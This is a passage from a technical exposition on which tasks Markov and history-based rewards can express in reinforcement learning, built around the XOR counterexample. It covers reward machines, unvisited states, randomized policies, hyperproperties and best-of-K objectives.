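| 0 | s0 | a1 in u₀, earns 0 | a2 in u₀, earns 0 | a1 in u₀, earns 0 | a2 in u₀, earns 0 |
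| 1 | s1 | a2 in u₁, earns 1 | a1 in u₂, earns 1 | a1 in u₁, earns 0 | a2 in u₂, earns 0 |
| 2 | s0 | a1 in u₂, earns 1 | a2 in u₁, earns 1 | a1 in u₁, earns 0 | a2 in u₂, earns 0 |
| 3 | s1 | a2 in u₁, earns 1 | a1 in u₂, earns 1 | a1 in u₁, earns 0 | a2 in u₂, earns 0 |

The acceptable policies earn 1 at every step except the first, so each has a value of γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1−γ), which is 9 at a discount factor of 0.9. The other two have a value of 0. This meets the equal criterion. The values are the same if the agent starts in s1, which is why the random start doesn't matter. (The published proof prints the value γ/(1−γ) next to the name of the policy that always takes the second action. This is a misprint, since the same proof has just given that policy a value of 0.)

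This much memory is enough because it splits s1 into two states in the augmented environment, (s1, u₁) and (s1, u₂). An agent that starts in s0 always arrives in s1 with the machine in u₁ if it has just taken a1, and in u₂ if it has just taken a2. In the original environment, π11 and π21 both put a weight of 4.74 on taking a1 in s1. In the augmented one, π11 puts that weight on taking a1 in (s1, u₁), and π21 puts it on taking a1 in (s1, u₂). Each of the four policies now has an entry of 4.74 where the other three have 0, so the designer can give the four policies any values, and all 15 acceptable sets and all 24 strict rankings become expressible.

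If the agent always starts in s0, two machine states are enough. The machine records whether the last action was a2 and gives a reward only in s1, when the action there differs from the previous one. Each acceptable policy then has a value of 0.9 + 0.729 + … = 4.74, and the others have 0. One state would not be enough, because a one-state machine is just a Markov reward. Subramani and colleagues' machine has a third state, which keeps the first action unrewarded even when the agent starts in s1.

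### What the machine pays to random policies

The task only concerns deterministic policies, but a learning agent usually passes through random ones on the way. Let p be the probability that a memoryless policy takes a1 in s0, and q the probability that it takes a1 in s1. At every step after the first, the machine compares two actions that the agent chose independently in different states. They differ with probability p(1−q) + (1−p)q, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the policy's value is

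V = 9·[p(1−q) + (1−p)q].

Multiplying out the bracket gives p + q − 2pq. A Markov reward in this environment could produce terms in p and in q, but never the product pq, because it adds up the agent's reward from each state separately. The product makes the value of an action in one state depend on the agent's behavior in the other.

The value reaches 9 only when p = 1 and q = 0, or when p = 0 and q = 1, so the two acceptable policies remain the only optimal ones when random memoryless policies are allowed. A policy that chooses its action by a fair coin toss at every step gets 4.5, while an agent that tosses a coin once at the start and then follows π12 or π21 forever gets 9. As noted earlier, every Markov reward gives these two agents equal value.

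The formula also suggests that learning could be difficult, an issue Abel and colleagues' framework leaves aside. If q = 1/2, the value is 4.5 for every p, and if p = 1/2, it is 4.5 for every q. An agent that begins by choosing at random in both states therefore gains nothing, on average, from changing its behavior in just one of them. A method that follows the exact gradient of the value would stay at that policy, although any imbalance, for instance from noisy samples, would be enough to move it towards one of the two acceptable policies.

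### Accepting everything except a2 in both states

As noted earlier, a Markov reward can express the set {π11, π12, π21}, from Abel and colleagues' Proposition 3.1, under the range criterion but not under the equal criterion. The obstacle is the same equation between occupancy measures.

Memory removes this gap. The previous section used a single penalty at step 1, but a reward machine can also work by giving a reward of 1 at every step unless the agent has just taken a2 twice in a row. The machine needs two states, one for "the last action was a2" and one for everything else, including the start. The three acceptable policies never take a2 twice in a row, so each receives 1 at every step and has a value of 10. The policy π22 receives 1 at step 0 and nothing afterwards, so its value is 1.

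A policy that takes a1 with probability p in one state and q in the other has value 1 + 9·[1 − (1−p)(1−q)] under this reward. It is optimal exactly when p = 1 or q = 1, so an optimal policy always takes a1 in at least one state and may do anything in the other. By Skalse and Abate's result, no Markov reward has this set of optimal policies, because the actions allowed in one state depend on what the policy does in the other.

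### Repairs that do without memory

Some methods express the XOR task without giving the reward memory. The proof that Markov reward fails also assumes that a policy's score is a single expected sum, and these methods drop that assumption instead.

Miura keeps the reward Markov but gives it two dimensions and a lower bound for each. In his example, which also uses a discount factor of 0.9, a1 earns (0, 0) and a2 earns (1, −1), and a policy is acceptable if its two values are at least 2 and −8. The discounted number of times the agent takes a2 must therefore be between 2 and 8. It is 0 for π11, 4.74 for π12, 5.26 for π21 and 10 for π22, so only π12 and π21 are acceptable, as intended. Miura proves that bounds of this kind can pick out any set of deterministic policies, using at most one dimension for each unacceptable policy, unless an acceptable policy and an unacceptable one have the same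 occupancy measure.

The bounds work for the listed policies but describe the task only loosely. A policy that tosses a fair coin at every step has a discounted count of 5, in the middle of the permitted range, even though it repeats its previous action half the time.

Subramani and colleagues give another solution, which applies a nonlinear function to the value of a Markov reward. The reward is −1 for a1 in s0 and for a2 in s1, and +1 for the other two state-action pairs. From a start in s0, π12 has a value of −10 and π21 has +10, while π11 and π22 have −0.53 and +0.53. Taking absolute values puts the acceptable policies at 10 and the others at 0.53. (With Subramani and colleagues' random start, the others get exactly 0.)

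An agent that tosses a coin once to choose which acceptable policy to follow has an expected sum halfway between −10 and +10. Its score is therefore 0, which is worse than either unacceptable policy's. But the reward machine gives this agent the full 9, because the machine evaluates each trajectory before averaging.

Subramani and colleagues show that the task remains inexpressible even if the reward also includes a bonus or penalty that depends on the probabilities the policy assigns to actions in the current state. For a deterministic policy, this term depends only on which action the policy takes, so it behaves like another Markov reward.

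They also express the task in linear temporal logic, with a formula that requires a1 to be followed by a2, and a2 by a1. As printed, the formula has no "always" in front, so it checks only the first two actions. That is enough for deterministic memoryless policies, which repeat the same two actions forever. A memoryless policy that chooses actions randomly satisfies the formula with probability p(1−q) + (1−p)q, so the formula and the reward machine rank all memoryless policies in the same order.

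### One trajectory contains all the evidence

Memory works in the XOR task because each of the four policies produces a different trajectory, and its first two steps reveal both of the agent's choices. The machine only has to remember the first choice until it can compare it with the second. If each trajectory included only one of the two states, selected at random, the machine could not compare the choices, however much it could store.

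Abel and colleagues explain their result to a wider audience with the task of circling a block in either direction, which has the same structure. The agent is on a ring of n cells and can move one cell clockwise or counterclockwise. The acceptable policies are "always clockwise" and "always counterclockwise". They choose different actions in every cell, so any Markov reward that made both optimal would make every policy optimal.

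A machine that stores the last direction and gives a reward of −1 for each reversal solves the problem. The acceptable policies never reverse, so their value is 0. Any other policy starts in one direction but doesn't choose that direction in every cell, so within the first n steps it reaches a cell where it turns back. From then on it moves back and forth between two cells and receives −1 at every step. With eight cells and a discount factor of 0.9, its value is at most −4.78.

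This is easy in the ring because the acceptable policies pass through every cell. In Abel and colleagues' other grid example, the agent should always move in the same direction on an open grid. An agent that always moves left there never leaves its starting row, so its trajectory doesn't show what it would do in the cells it doesn't visit.

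## Policies that differ only in states the agent never visits

Alongside XOR, Abel and colleagues give a second counterexample, in which the problem is a state that the agent never reaches. It also has two states and two actions, but an agent that takes a2 in s0 now stays in s0. The only acceptable policy is π21, which takes a2 in s0 and a1 in s1. An agent that follows π21 never gets to s1, so it behaves exactly like one that follows π22, which would take a2 there. With a discount factor of 0.9, every Markov reward gives both policies a value of 10·R(s0, a2), and π21 cannot come out ahead. (Calculations below without a cited source are derivations.)

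This is the exception, noted earlier, to the rule that a Markov reward can single out any one deterministic policy.

### Why memory makes no difference

Under both π21 and π22 the history is s0, a2, s0, a2 and so on, so at each step a reward machine is in the same state and gives the same reward for both policies. Unlimited memory doesn't help, because the histories are identical. Even a reward that assigns an arbitrary score to each complete infinite trajectory can't distinguish them, since both policies produce the same trajectory. In terms of the earlier test, the two policies have the same trajectory distribution as well as the same occupancy measure.

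Subramani and colleagues show in Proposition B.36 that much more flexible ways of evaluating policies also fail. In their environment, the agent can stay in s0 or move to a second state, where both of its two actions keep it there. The two policies they compare always stay in s0 and differ only in what they would do in the second state. The designer may use any number of Markov rewards and rank the resulting lists of values by any rule, such as comparing the first values and using the second only to break ties. But each Markov reward gives both policies the same value, which is the reward for staying in s0 divided by 1−γ, so the two lists are identical and every rule ranks the policies equally.

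Subramani and colleagues also prove that this method can express exactly the same orderings of memoryless policies as an arbitrary ranking of trajectory distributions. Of the 17 formalisms they compare, only two can separate the policies. One is to assign a number directly to each policy, such as 1 for the first policy and 0 for all others, and the other is to write down the ordering.

Such a function needs the policy itself as its input, for instance as a table of actions. It can't be computed from the agent's behavior, which is the only input a reward function receives. Abel and colleagues mention a finding by James MacGlashan and colleagues that rewards from human trainers tend to depend on the learner's entire policy. But a trainer who only watches the agent can't tell these two policies apart either.

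### Moving in the same direction from a fixed start

In Abel and colleagues' grid task, the acceptable policies are "always left", "always right", "always up" and "always down". Suppose the grid is 3×3, the agent starts in the center, and its moves always succeed unless a wall blocks them, in which case it stays where it is. Under "always left", the agent visits only the center and the middle cell of the left edge, where it stays.

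The policy still has to specify an action for each of the other seven cells. With four actions per cell, 4⁷ = 16,384 policies share this trajectory, and only one of them is acceptable. No reward, whatever its memory, can rank the acceptable policy above the other 16,383. On a 5×5 grid, 4²² policies, or about 17.6 trillion, share the trajectory.

A designer who cares only about what the agent does could accept any policy that produces one of the four straight trajectories. There are 4 × 16,384 = 65,536 such policies, a quarter of all 262,144 deterministic policies. A reward machine can express this larger set by storing the agent's first action. It needs five machine states, one for the start and one for each direction. It gives a reward of −1 for each step whose action differs from the first, and 0 otherwise. Every policy in the set therefore has a value of 0. All other policies change direction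 at the second step, so their values are at most −0.9.

On this grid, the designer does not need the memory. The four straight paths share only the center cell, so once the agent has left the center, its position shows which way it went. A Markov reward can give −1 whenever the agent is in the middle cell of an edge and does anything except push against the wall, and 0 otherwise. This makes the same 65,536 policies optimal. For this start, the unvisited cells are therefore the only reason no Markov reward can express the original set of four.

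Memory becomes necessary if the grid wraps around, so that an agent leaving on the left re-enters on the right. "Always left" and "always right" then pass through the same three cells in opposite directions, and the agent's position no longer determines which way it set out. With a discount factor of 0.9, an even mixture of these two policies has the same occupancy measure as a mixture of policies that turn back. In the second mixture, the policies that turn back after one step have a total weight of 0.63 and those that turn back after two have 0.37, each split evenly between the two starting directions. By the convex-hull test, no Markov reward can express even the larger set, under either criterion.

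The machine that remembers the first action still works on this grid. A policy that doesn't go straight must change direction by its third step, so its value is at most −0.81. But each straight trajectory leaves six cells unvisited, so 4⁶ = 4,096 policies share it, and the original set of four policies still can't be expressed.

### Starting elsewhere, or judging from every state

If the agent sometimes starts in s1, the difference between π21 and π22 affects what happens. Suppose it starts in each state half the time, and a Markov reward gives 0 for π21's action in the current state and −1 for the other action. Then π21 has a value of 0. Every other policy starts with a wrong action at least half the time, so its value is at most −1/2. The same kind of reward, which requires no memory, works for any single deterministic policy in any finite environment if the agent could start in any state.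 When several policies are acceptable, a random start can create a new obstacle, because each trajectory may still show only part of the policy.

In their *Appendix*, Abel and colleagues discuss an all-states criterion, which requires good policies to beat bad ones from every state. Read literally, this criterion makes no inexpressible task expressible, because the start state is one of those states. In the example, π21 and π22 still tie in s0.

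A weaker version of the criterion requires each good policy to be optimal from every state, but a bad policy only has to be suboptimal from at least one. The reward just described meets this requirement for π21, since π22 is suboptimal from s1. Skalse and Abate use this sense of "optimal" in their result about lists of allowed actions, so {π21} is an expressible task under their definition. So whether a Markov reward can express this example depends on which states the definition of optimality covers.

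The grid task fails even under the weaker version. Skalse and Abate's result, which they illustrate with this task, implies that all four directions would have to be allowed in every cell, so all 262,144 policies would be optimal. Adding memory doesn't solve this. From any starting cell, a policy that goes left in the top row and right in the other two rows produces the same trajectory as either "always left" or "always right". If those two are optimal from every cell, so is this one, even under a history-based reward that starts each time with an empty memory.

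### Restating the task in terms of trajectories

A designer can also keep the environment and the criterion unchanged and treat policies that produce the same behavior as equivalent. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) does this for policies whose actions may depend on the time as well as the state. If a policy cannot reach a state at a given time, the paper replaces the policy's action for that state and time with a fixed default. Policies that become identical count as equivalent, and the search for good policies needs to consider only one from each group.

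The corresponding rule for acceptable policy sets is that a set must include either all or none of the policies with a given trajectory distribution. The set {π21} breaks this rule, and {π21, π22} satisfies it. In a deterministic environment with a fixed start, a reward with memory can express every set that satisfies the rule, by the earlier argument about the first |S| steps.

Abel and colleagues did something similar when they measured learning. They designed a reward for a set of two very cautious policies in a grid world with a goal and a fire, where the agent slips sideways on 35% of its moves. They then trained an agent with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of every action in every state, and tracked how closely its preferred policy matched one of the two. According to the appendix, they compared the policies only along the trajectory that the agent's policy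 produced. A perfect score therefore meant that the agent's policy matched one of the two in the states the agent would reach, although the main text describes the policies as identical.

But replacing policies with single trajectories can lose too much information. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, considers a trajectory in which the agent risked entering a difficult region but happened to avoid it. Judging the agent by this trajectory requires an assumption about how it would have behaved in that region. The distribution over all trajectories contains this information if the agent has some probability of visiting the region. This is a reason to group policies by their trajectory distributions when the environment involves chance.

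### Whether a preference about unvisited states is a task

Abel and colleagues call XOR a more interesting case than the {π21} example, which they compare to Pitis's Axiom 5, the "irrelevance of unrealizable actions". This axiom rules out such preferences. It applies to pairs of a start state and a policy: if two policies generate identical random processes from a given start state, the agent must be indifferent between following them from that state.

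The axiom is part of Pitis's proposed minimal account of rational planning. It also ensures that "take action a now, then follow policy Π" has a definite value in each state. Without the axiom, this value could depend on what the agent's first-step policy would have done in a different state. Pitis proves that every value function based on a Markov reward satisfies the axiom. Bowling and colleagues do not need to state it separately, because their preferences apply to distributions over histories, and π21 and π22 give the same distribution.

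The axiom requires indifference between π21 and π22 when the agent starts in s0, but allows a strong preference when the agent starts in s1. Pitis also allows preferences between lotteries over different start states, and compares the designer to someone choosing from behind a "veil of ignorance", who does not know which situation the agent will face. A designer who thinks the agent might start in s1 can therefore prefer π21 without violating the axiom.

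Someone who builds a machine may care a great deal about how it would behave in an emergency that will probably never happen. A reward can express this preference if the emergency has a small but positive probability. Suppose that taking a2 in s0 leads to s1 with probability 0.001, and that both actions in s1 lead back to s0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected discounted number of visits to s1 is about 0.009 under either policy. A penalty of 1 for taking a2 in s1 separates the policies by about 0.009, and a penalty of 1,000 separates them by about 9. The penalty needed for a given margin is roughly inversely proportional to the probability of reaching s1, and no penalty is large enough when that probability is zero.

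If a designer cares about s1 even though the agent never reaches it in her model, she probably doesn't fully trust the model. She can account for that doubt by adding a small chance that the agent starts in s1 or moves there. Requiring one reward to realize the task separately in the original environment and in a modified one would not work, because π21 and π22 would still tie in the original.

A designer might still prefer π21 even if she is certain that the agent will never visit s1. Her preference is then about the policy itself rather than anything that will happen. It seems reasonable to follow Pitis in not counting it as a task for a reward to express. If she has some other reason to insist on π21, she can inspect the policy.

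An agent can also learn from a reward which action is preferred in a state that its final policy never visits. In Subramani and colleagues' environment, suppose a Markov reward gives 0 for the preferred policy's actions and −1 for all others. The two policies still tie from s0. But an agent that learns by Q-learning, sometimes tries random actions and regularly restarts from s0 will sometimes enter the second state. With enough such visits, it learns that one action there gives −1 and the other gives 0, so its final policy includes the preferred action. This doesn't count as realizing the task in Abel and colleagues' framework, which sets the learning process aside. The method also works only if the agent can reach the state during learning.

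## The same task when each trajectory shows only one of the states

The reward machine for the XOR task stores the agent's choice in one state until the agent makes its choice in the other. Suppose instead that a fair coin picks s0 or s1, the agent takes one action there, and the trajectory ends. The acceptable policies are still π12 and π21. The agent visits each state half the time, so this version has none of the unreachable states of the previous section, and the four policies have four different trajectory distributions. But no reward can express the task, however much it remembers. (Calculations below without a cited source are derivations.)

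There are only four possible trajectories, each consisting of one state and one action. A history-based reward can do no more than assign a number f to each of them. The values of the acceptable policies are

V(π12) = ½·f(s0, a1) + ½·f(s1, a2)

V(π21) = ½·f(s0, a2) + ½·f(s1, a1)

and they add up to half the sum of all four numbers. The values of π11 and π22 add up to the same total, so

V(π12) + V(π21) = V(π11) + V(π22).

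The acceptable policies therefore can't both be better than the unacceptable ones under either criterion. In terms of the earlier test, an even mixture of π12 and π21 gives each trajectory probability 1/4, as does an even mixture of π11 and π22. A biased coin changes the weights of the two states, but the equation still holds.

Each trajectory ends after one step, so the reward has no earlier steps to depend on, and history-based rewards can express only what Markov rewards can. But in the alternating environment, memory made every acceptable set and every strict ranking expressible.

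### Situations that never occur together

Suppose an office receives one application, from an applicant who is of kind A or kind B with equal probability. The office interviews the applicant by phone or in person, and it must treat both kinds alike. The acceptable policies are therefore "everyone by phone" and "everyone in person", while the two policies that treat the kinds differently are unacceptable. This is the XOR task with the names of the two actions swapped for one kind of applicant.

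Suppose the designer scores the office by its record of the application, and "everyone by phone" scores higher than "A by phone, B in person". The two policies differ only in how they treat B, so a phone interview with a B must score higher than an in-person one. But then "A in person, B by phone" scores higher than "everyone in person", so an unacceptable policy scores above an acceptable one.

The record of a phone interview with a B doesn't show whether the office followed its instructions, because that depends on what it would have done with an A, and no A applied. The designer could choose phone interviews herself and reward them with a Markov reward, but her instructions left that choice to the office.

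### The grid with a random start

The same obstacle affects the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid. If the agent starts in a random cell of the 3×3 grid with walls, unvisited cells are no longer the problem. Any two different policies then have different trajectory distributions, because the agent might start in a cell where they disagree.

The earlier policy goes left in the top row and right in the other two, and its mirror image does the opposite. From any starting cell, one of them acts like "always left" and the other like "always right". The values of these two unacceptable policies therefore add up to the same total as the values of "always left" and "always right", for any reward with or without memory.

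A reward machine can still penalize every change of direction within a trajectory. A direct count gives 1,112 deterministic policies, out of 262,144, that never incur this penalty, including the four acceptable ones. The others also move in a straight line from every starting cell, but their direction depends on the starting cell.

If each move had a small chance of going in a random direction, the agent would eventually visit all nine cells. A record of its choices would then be enough to identify the four acceptable policies.

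### A fresh coin at every step

A reward with memory can also express the two-state task if the trajectory continues and a new coin toss determines the state at each step. The machine stores the agent's last action in each state, with a blank for a state not yet visited. It gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent's action differs from the one stored for the other state.

The acceptable policies earn 1 at every step once the agent has visited both states. At step t, the chance that all earlier coin tosses chose the current state is (1/2)ᵗ, so the expected reward is 1 − (1/2)ᵗ. With a discount factor of 0.9, each acceptable policy has value

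Σ 0.9ᵗ·(1 − 0.5ᵗ) = 9 − 0.45/0.55 ≈ 8.18, summed over t ≥ 1.

The other two policies never earn anything, so their value is 0.

This machine has nine states, but a two-state machine that records only whether the last step was a2 in s0 is enough. The smaller machine gives a reward of 1 for every a2 and subtracts 40/9 when a2 in s1 comes directly after a2 in s0. The acceptable policies take a2 half the time and never incur the deduction, so their value is 5. Both π11 and π22 have value 0. π11 receives no reward, while π22 receives 10 for taking a2 but loses 10 in deductions, because it incurs one with probability 1/4 at each step from step 1 onward.

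Whether a reward can express the task depends on whether a single trajectory can contain both states. Suppose the trajectory usually ends after one action, but with probability ε the agent moves to the other state and acts once more. A machine that gives a reward of 1 when the two actions differ assigns the acceptable policies a value of 0.9ε and the others 0, so the task is expressible for any positive ε. But if every trajectory's return is at most B in absolute value, no reward can separate the acceptable policies from the others by more than 2Bε, because trajectories with only one state contribute equally to both sides of the equation. When ε is very small, separating the policies by a fixed amount therefore requires very large rewards.

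Sometimes the designer can choose where a trajectory ends. If each of the office's thousand applications is a separate trajectory, the machine's memory resets between applicants and the machine cannot express the instructions. If the whole year's work is one trajectory, the machine can compare how the office treated the two kinds.

### The independence axiom

Miura remarks that acceptable sets of this kind can be seen as violating the independence axiom, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four. Under this axiom, a designer who prefers one lottery to another must still prefer it after mixing both, in the same proportion, with any third lottery. Here the lotteries are trajectory distributions.

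The designer prefers π12 to π11, so by independence she must prefer an even mixture of π12 and π21 to an even mixture of π11 and π21. She also prefers π21 to π22, so she must prefer an even mixture of π11 and π21 to an even mixture of π11 and π22. By transitivity, she prefers the mixture of π12 and π21 to the mixture of π11 and π22, but these are the same lottery.

Subramani and colleagues note that when an environment has only finitely many trajectories, any ordering of trajectory distributions that no trajectory score can express must violate independence or continuity, two of the four axioms. If preferences ought to satisfy all four, they say, one may wonder whether more expressive formalisms are worth having.

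The office example is a reason to doubt that independence should always hold. Both unequal policies are unacceptable. But if the office tosses a coin for each applicant to decide which policy to apply, every applicant has an even chance of a phone interview. A designer could reasonably approve of this procedure while rejecting both policies, because the coin removes any connection between an applicant's kind and their treatment. Independence is more convincing when the designer judges each outcome on its own, but here she cares about how the outcomes for the two kinds compare.

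### A nonlinear function of the expected reward

For the alternating version, Subramani and colleagues took the absolute value of the expected reward. The same method works here, with the same Markov reward of −1 or +1 for each action. The expected reward is −1 for π12, +1 for π21 and 0 for the other two policies, so its absolute value is 1 for both acceptable policies and 0 for the others.

The absolute value has to come after the averaging. Each trajectory has a reward of −1 or +1, so taking absolute values first would give every policy a score of 1. No other function applied before averaging would do better. Subramani and colleagues prove that functions applied to each trajectory's return before averaging can express exactly the same policy orderings as arbitrary trajectory scores. Their proof chooses the reward and discount factor so that no two trajectories have the same return, and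 the function can then map each return to its trajectory's score.

The function must also be able to fall as the expected reward rises, because a strictly increasing function leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Subramani and colleagues suggest several restrictions that future work could place on such functions to make them more realistic. One of these, monotonicity, would rule out this repair.

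If a random policy takes a1 with probability p in s0 and q in s1, its score is |p − q|. In the office example, this is the difference between the rates of phone interviews for the two kinds, which the designer would want to minimize.

This score can't be determined from a single trajectory. Suppose the designer estimates it by taking the absolute value of the average reward over n trajectories. Acceptable policies always get an estimate of 1. Unacceptable policies also get 1 when n = 1, but their estimate averages 1/2 when n = 2 and about 0.08 when n = 100.

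### Two rewards with lower bounds

Miura's two-dimensional reward, (0, 0) for a1 and (1, −1) for a2, also works here if the lower bounds are 1/4 and −3/4. A policy is then acceptable if its overall probability of taking a2 is between 1/4 and 3/4. This probability is 0 for π11, 1/2 for π12 and π21, and 1 for π22, so π12 and π21 are the only acceptable deterministic policies, as required.

Many random policies also meet the bounds. With p and q as before, a policy meets them when p + q is between 1/2 and 3/2. Three quarters of all possible pairs (p, q) satisfy this condition, including the pair for choosing by a fair coin toss in both states.

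Tightening the bounds would not exclude the fair coin. Miura proves that suitable bounds exist exactly when no unacceptable policy's occupancy measure lies in the convex hull of the acceptable policies' occupancy measures. The fair coin's occupancy measure is an even mixture of those of π12 and π21, so it meets any bounds that both of them meet. If the designer adds the fair coin to the unacceptable list, no number of dimensions is enough. Letting the rewards depend on the history doesn't help either, since each trajectory is a single state-action pair.

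Miura mentions another way to use several rewards, accepting the Pareto-optimal policies, and leaves it for future work. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every reward and better on at least one, and a policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it. This approach can't express the XOR task, because an acceptable policy would have to dominate each unacceptable one. If π12 dominates both π11 and π22, then it also dominates π21, because the equation between the values holds for each reward separately. But π21 is acceptable, so it should be Pareto-optimal. If π12 dominates one of the unacceptable policies and π21 dominates the other, then on some reward the acceptable policies have a higher total value than the unacceptable ones, which contradicts the equation. The remaining cases are the same with the names exchanged.

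### Comparing two trajectories of the same policy

A more direct solution is to run the policy twice, with independent coin tosses, and reward the pair of trajectories. The reward is 1 if the two trajectories show different states and different actions, and 0 otherwise. The states differ half the time. When they do, the actions always differ under π12 and π21 and never differ under π11 and π22. The acceptable policies therefore have an expected reward of 1/2, and the others have 0.

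This avoids the earlier equation because the probability of a pair of trajectories is a product of two probabilities. The score of a random policy is ½·[p(1−q) + (1−p)q], which contains the product pq, as the reward machine's value did in the alternating version. The three repairs treat the fair coin differently:

| Method | π12 and π21 | π11 and π22 | Fair coin in both states |
|---|---|---|---|
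| Absolute value of the expected reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two rewards with bounds | accepted | rejected | accepted |
| Reward for a pair of trajectories | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |

Comparing two trajectories is closely related to applying the nonlinear function. If X and X′ are the rewards from two independent runs of the same policy, the expected value of X·X′ is the square of the expected value of X. So a designer who squares the expected reward instead of taking its absolute value is already scoring pairs of trajectories.

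Both runs must use the same policy. If the first run could follow π11 and the second π22, the actions would always differ, and this pair of unacceptable policies would receive the full 1/2. In the office, the reward would be 1 when two applicants of different kinds get the same type of interview. Suppose one clerk interviews applicants of kind A by phone and kind B in person, while another does the reverse. The two clerks have opposite biases, but they would pass every comparison between different kinds of applicant, because the first clerk's interviews with one kind are of the same type as the second clerk's interviews with the other.

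Pairs of trajectories are also enough for the grid with a random start. The designer runs the policy from two random cells and gives a reward of −1 if the first moves differ. The four acceptable policies score 0. Any other deterministic policy chooses different directions in at least two cells, so the first moves differ with probability at least 16/81, and its score is at most about −0.20.

Other tasks may require more runs. If each run starts in one of n equally likely states and the agent acts once, n independent runs include all n states with probability n!/nⁿ, which is about 9% for n = 4. When they do, they show the whole deterministic policy, so a reward for n runs can express any acceptable set.

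### Specifications that compare several executions

In computer science, a hyperproperty is a requirement on a set of executions rather than on each execution separately. HyperLTL is a language for writing such requirements. It extends linear temporal logic with the phrases "for every trajectory" and "there is a trajectory". In HyperLTL, the XOR task requires that for all trajectories τ and τ′, if τ shows s0 and τ′ shows s1, their actions differ. Among the deterministic policies, only π12 and π21 satisfy this. The fair coin does not, because it can produce a trajectory showing s0 and another showing s1 with the same action.

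*HypRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) turns HyperLTL formulas into rewards for reinforcement learning. In its main example, a firefighter on a grid must put out every fire and a medic must reach every victim. The two must stay close together, and the medic must stay out of each burning cell until the fire there is out. The formula requires that for every path of the firefighter there is a path of the medic that meets these conditions.

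The method first replaces each "there is a trajectory" with a function that constructs the required trajectory from the ones mentioned earlier in the formula. It then joins the trajectories step by step into one and scores how well the result satisfies the formula. Finally, an ordinary learning algorithm uses that score as its reward. On a 3×3 grid, the medic needed an average of about 144 steps to complete the rescue with this reward, compared with 787 with a hand-designed one.

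However, Hsu and colleagues look for a separate policy for each trajectory in the formula. That makes sense for a firefighter and a medic, but not for the XOR task. Given the XOR formula, π11 for one trajectory and π22 for the other would fully satisfy their objective, like the two clerks. The designer would also have to require that both trajectories come from one policy. *HyPOLE* (2026) applies hyperproperties to multi-agent learning in environments that the agents only partly observe.

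Other researchers study how to check such requirements in a known environment. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (2020) considers requirements written in HyperPCTL, a language for comparing probabilities across executions. It shows that checking them is undecidable in general when an agent chooses actions, but decidable when the policies are deterministic and memoryless, as in Abel and colleagues' framework, because there are only finitely many such policies. One of its case studies is about timing attacks, in which an attacker infers a secret from how long a computation takes. Preventing these attacks requires comparing runs with different secrets, so the requirement has the same structure as the office's instructions.

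*Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a narrower class, which includes comparisons between the probabilities of reaching particular states. These comparisons can allow a tolerance, so they suit a weaker form of the office's instructions that requires only roughly equal chances of a phone interview for the two kinds of applicant.

### The best of several attempts

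Work on language models often uses another objective defined over several runs. For difficult problems such as writing code or proving theorems, developers often let a model make K attempts and count only the best one. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) studies the expected return of the best attempt. The reward within each attempt is Markov, but the objective is a nonlinear function of the distribution over trajectories.

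Their agent remembers its earlier attempts, which can improve its results. In their example, a safe action usually earns 1/2 and a risky one earns 1 with probability 1/4. If the safe action fails 10% of the time and the agent keeps the better of two attempts, the best plan without memory of the first attempt is to try each action once, which earns 0.5875 on average. An agent that tries the safe action first, and takes the risk only if it has secured 1/2, averages 0.6075.

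For such an agent, the K attempts form one long trajectory, and a reward with memory can express the objective by giving, after each attempt, any improvement on the best return so far. Poiani and colleagues prove that the agent needs to track only its current state, its position in the sequence, the best return from earlier attempts and its return so far in the current one. Finding an exactly optimal policy is NP-hard, but the paper gives a polynomial-time method for getting arbitrarily close. Learning such a policy takes about K times as many samples as ordinary reinforcement learning.

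This kind of agent could exploit the two-run reward for the XOR task by taking a1 throughout the first run and a2 throughout the second. It would receive the full 1/2 without following either acceptable policy. The agent only needs to remember the number of the current run, which Poiani and colleagues allow even their memoryless policies to use.

If the agent must use the same memoryless policy in every attempt, counting only the best attempt still can't express the XOR task for any K. Each attempt earns a number that depends on its state and action, and raising one of these numbers never lowers the expected maximum. The task requires π12 to score higher than π11, so a2 must earn more than a1 in s1, the only state where the two policies differ. It also requires π21 to score higher than π22, so a1 must earn more than a2 in s1, which contradicts the first requirement.

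## Tasks that require or forbid randomness

In the tasks so far, the acceptable policies were deterministic, as Abel and colleagues require. But a designer may also care about how an agent randomizes. She might want it to allocate a scarce good by a fair lottery, or never to leave an important decision to chance. These tasks fall outside Theorem 4.1. Some of them remain inexpressible with unlimited memory, even if the agent makes only one decision and there is no unvisited state in which it could have made another. (Calculations below without a cited source are derivations.)

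### One choice, made once

Subramani and colleagues use an environment in which the agent takes a1 or a2 in the start state and has no further choices. A memoryless policy is then just a number p, the probability of a1. There are only two possible trajectories, so a history-based reward amounts to two numbers, f1 for the trajectory that begins with a1 and f2 for the other. The value of a policy is

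V(p) = p·f1 + (1−p)·f2.

This is a straight line in p, so a reward can rank the policies in only three ways. If f1 is larger than f2, a higher p is always better. If f1 is smaller, a lower p is always better. If the two are equal, all policies tie.

Each of these tasks needs a different ranking:

- The threshold task: the agent should take a1 with probability at least 1/2. All policies that do so tie, and they beat all the others, which also tie.
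- The no-mixing task: always taking a1 and always taking a2 tie, and both beat every policy that randomizes.
- The fair-coin task: p = 1/2 beats every other policy.

The threshold task comes from Subramani and colleagues' Proposition B.34. It requires p = 1 to rank above p = 0, so f1 must be larger than f2. The line then keeps rising after p = 1/2, so p = 1 also ranks above p = 1/2, although the task requires them to tie.

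The no-mixing task extends their Proposition B.35, whose proof needs only one randomizing policy. That policy's value lies between those of the two pure actions, so it ties with both if they tie and beats one of them otherwise.

The fair-coin task fails for a similar reason. V(1/2) is the average of V(0) and V(1), so at least one pure action does as well as the coin.

In the XOR task with one state per trajectory, a trajectory doesn't show what the agent would have done in the other state. Here, every trajectory includes the agent's only state, but it shows which action the agent took, not the probability of taking it.

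### The threshold task without the ties

A Markov reward can express the threshold task if the acceptable policies don't need to have equal value. A reward of 1 for a1 and 0 for a2 gives each policy a value of p. Every acceptable policy has a value of at least 1/2 and every other policy has less, so the reward meets the range criterion. An agent that maximizes this reward always takes a1, which is acceptable.

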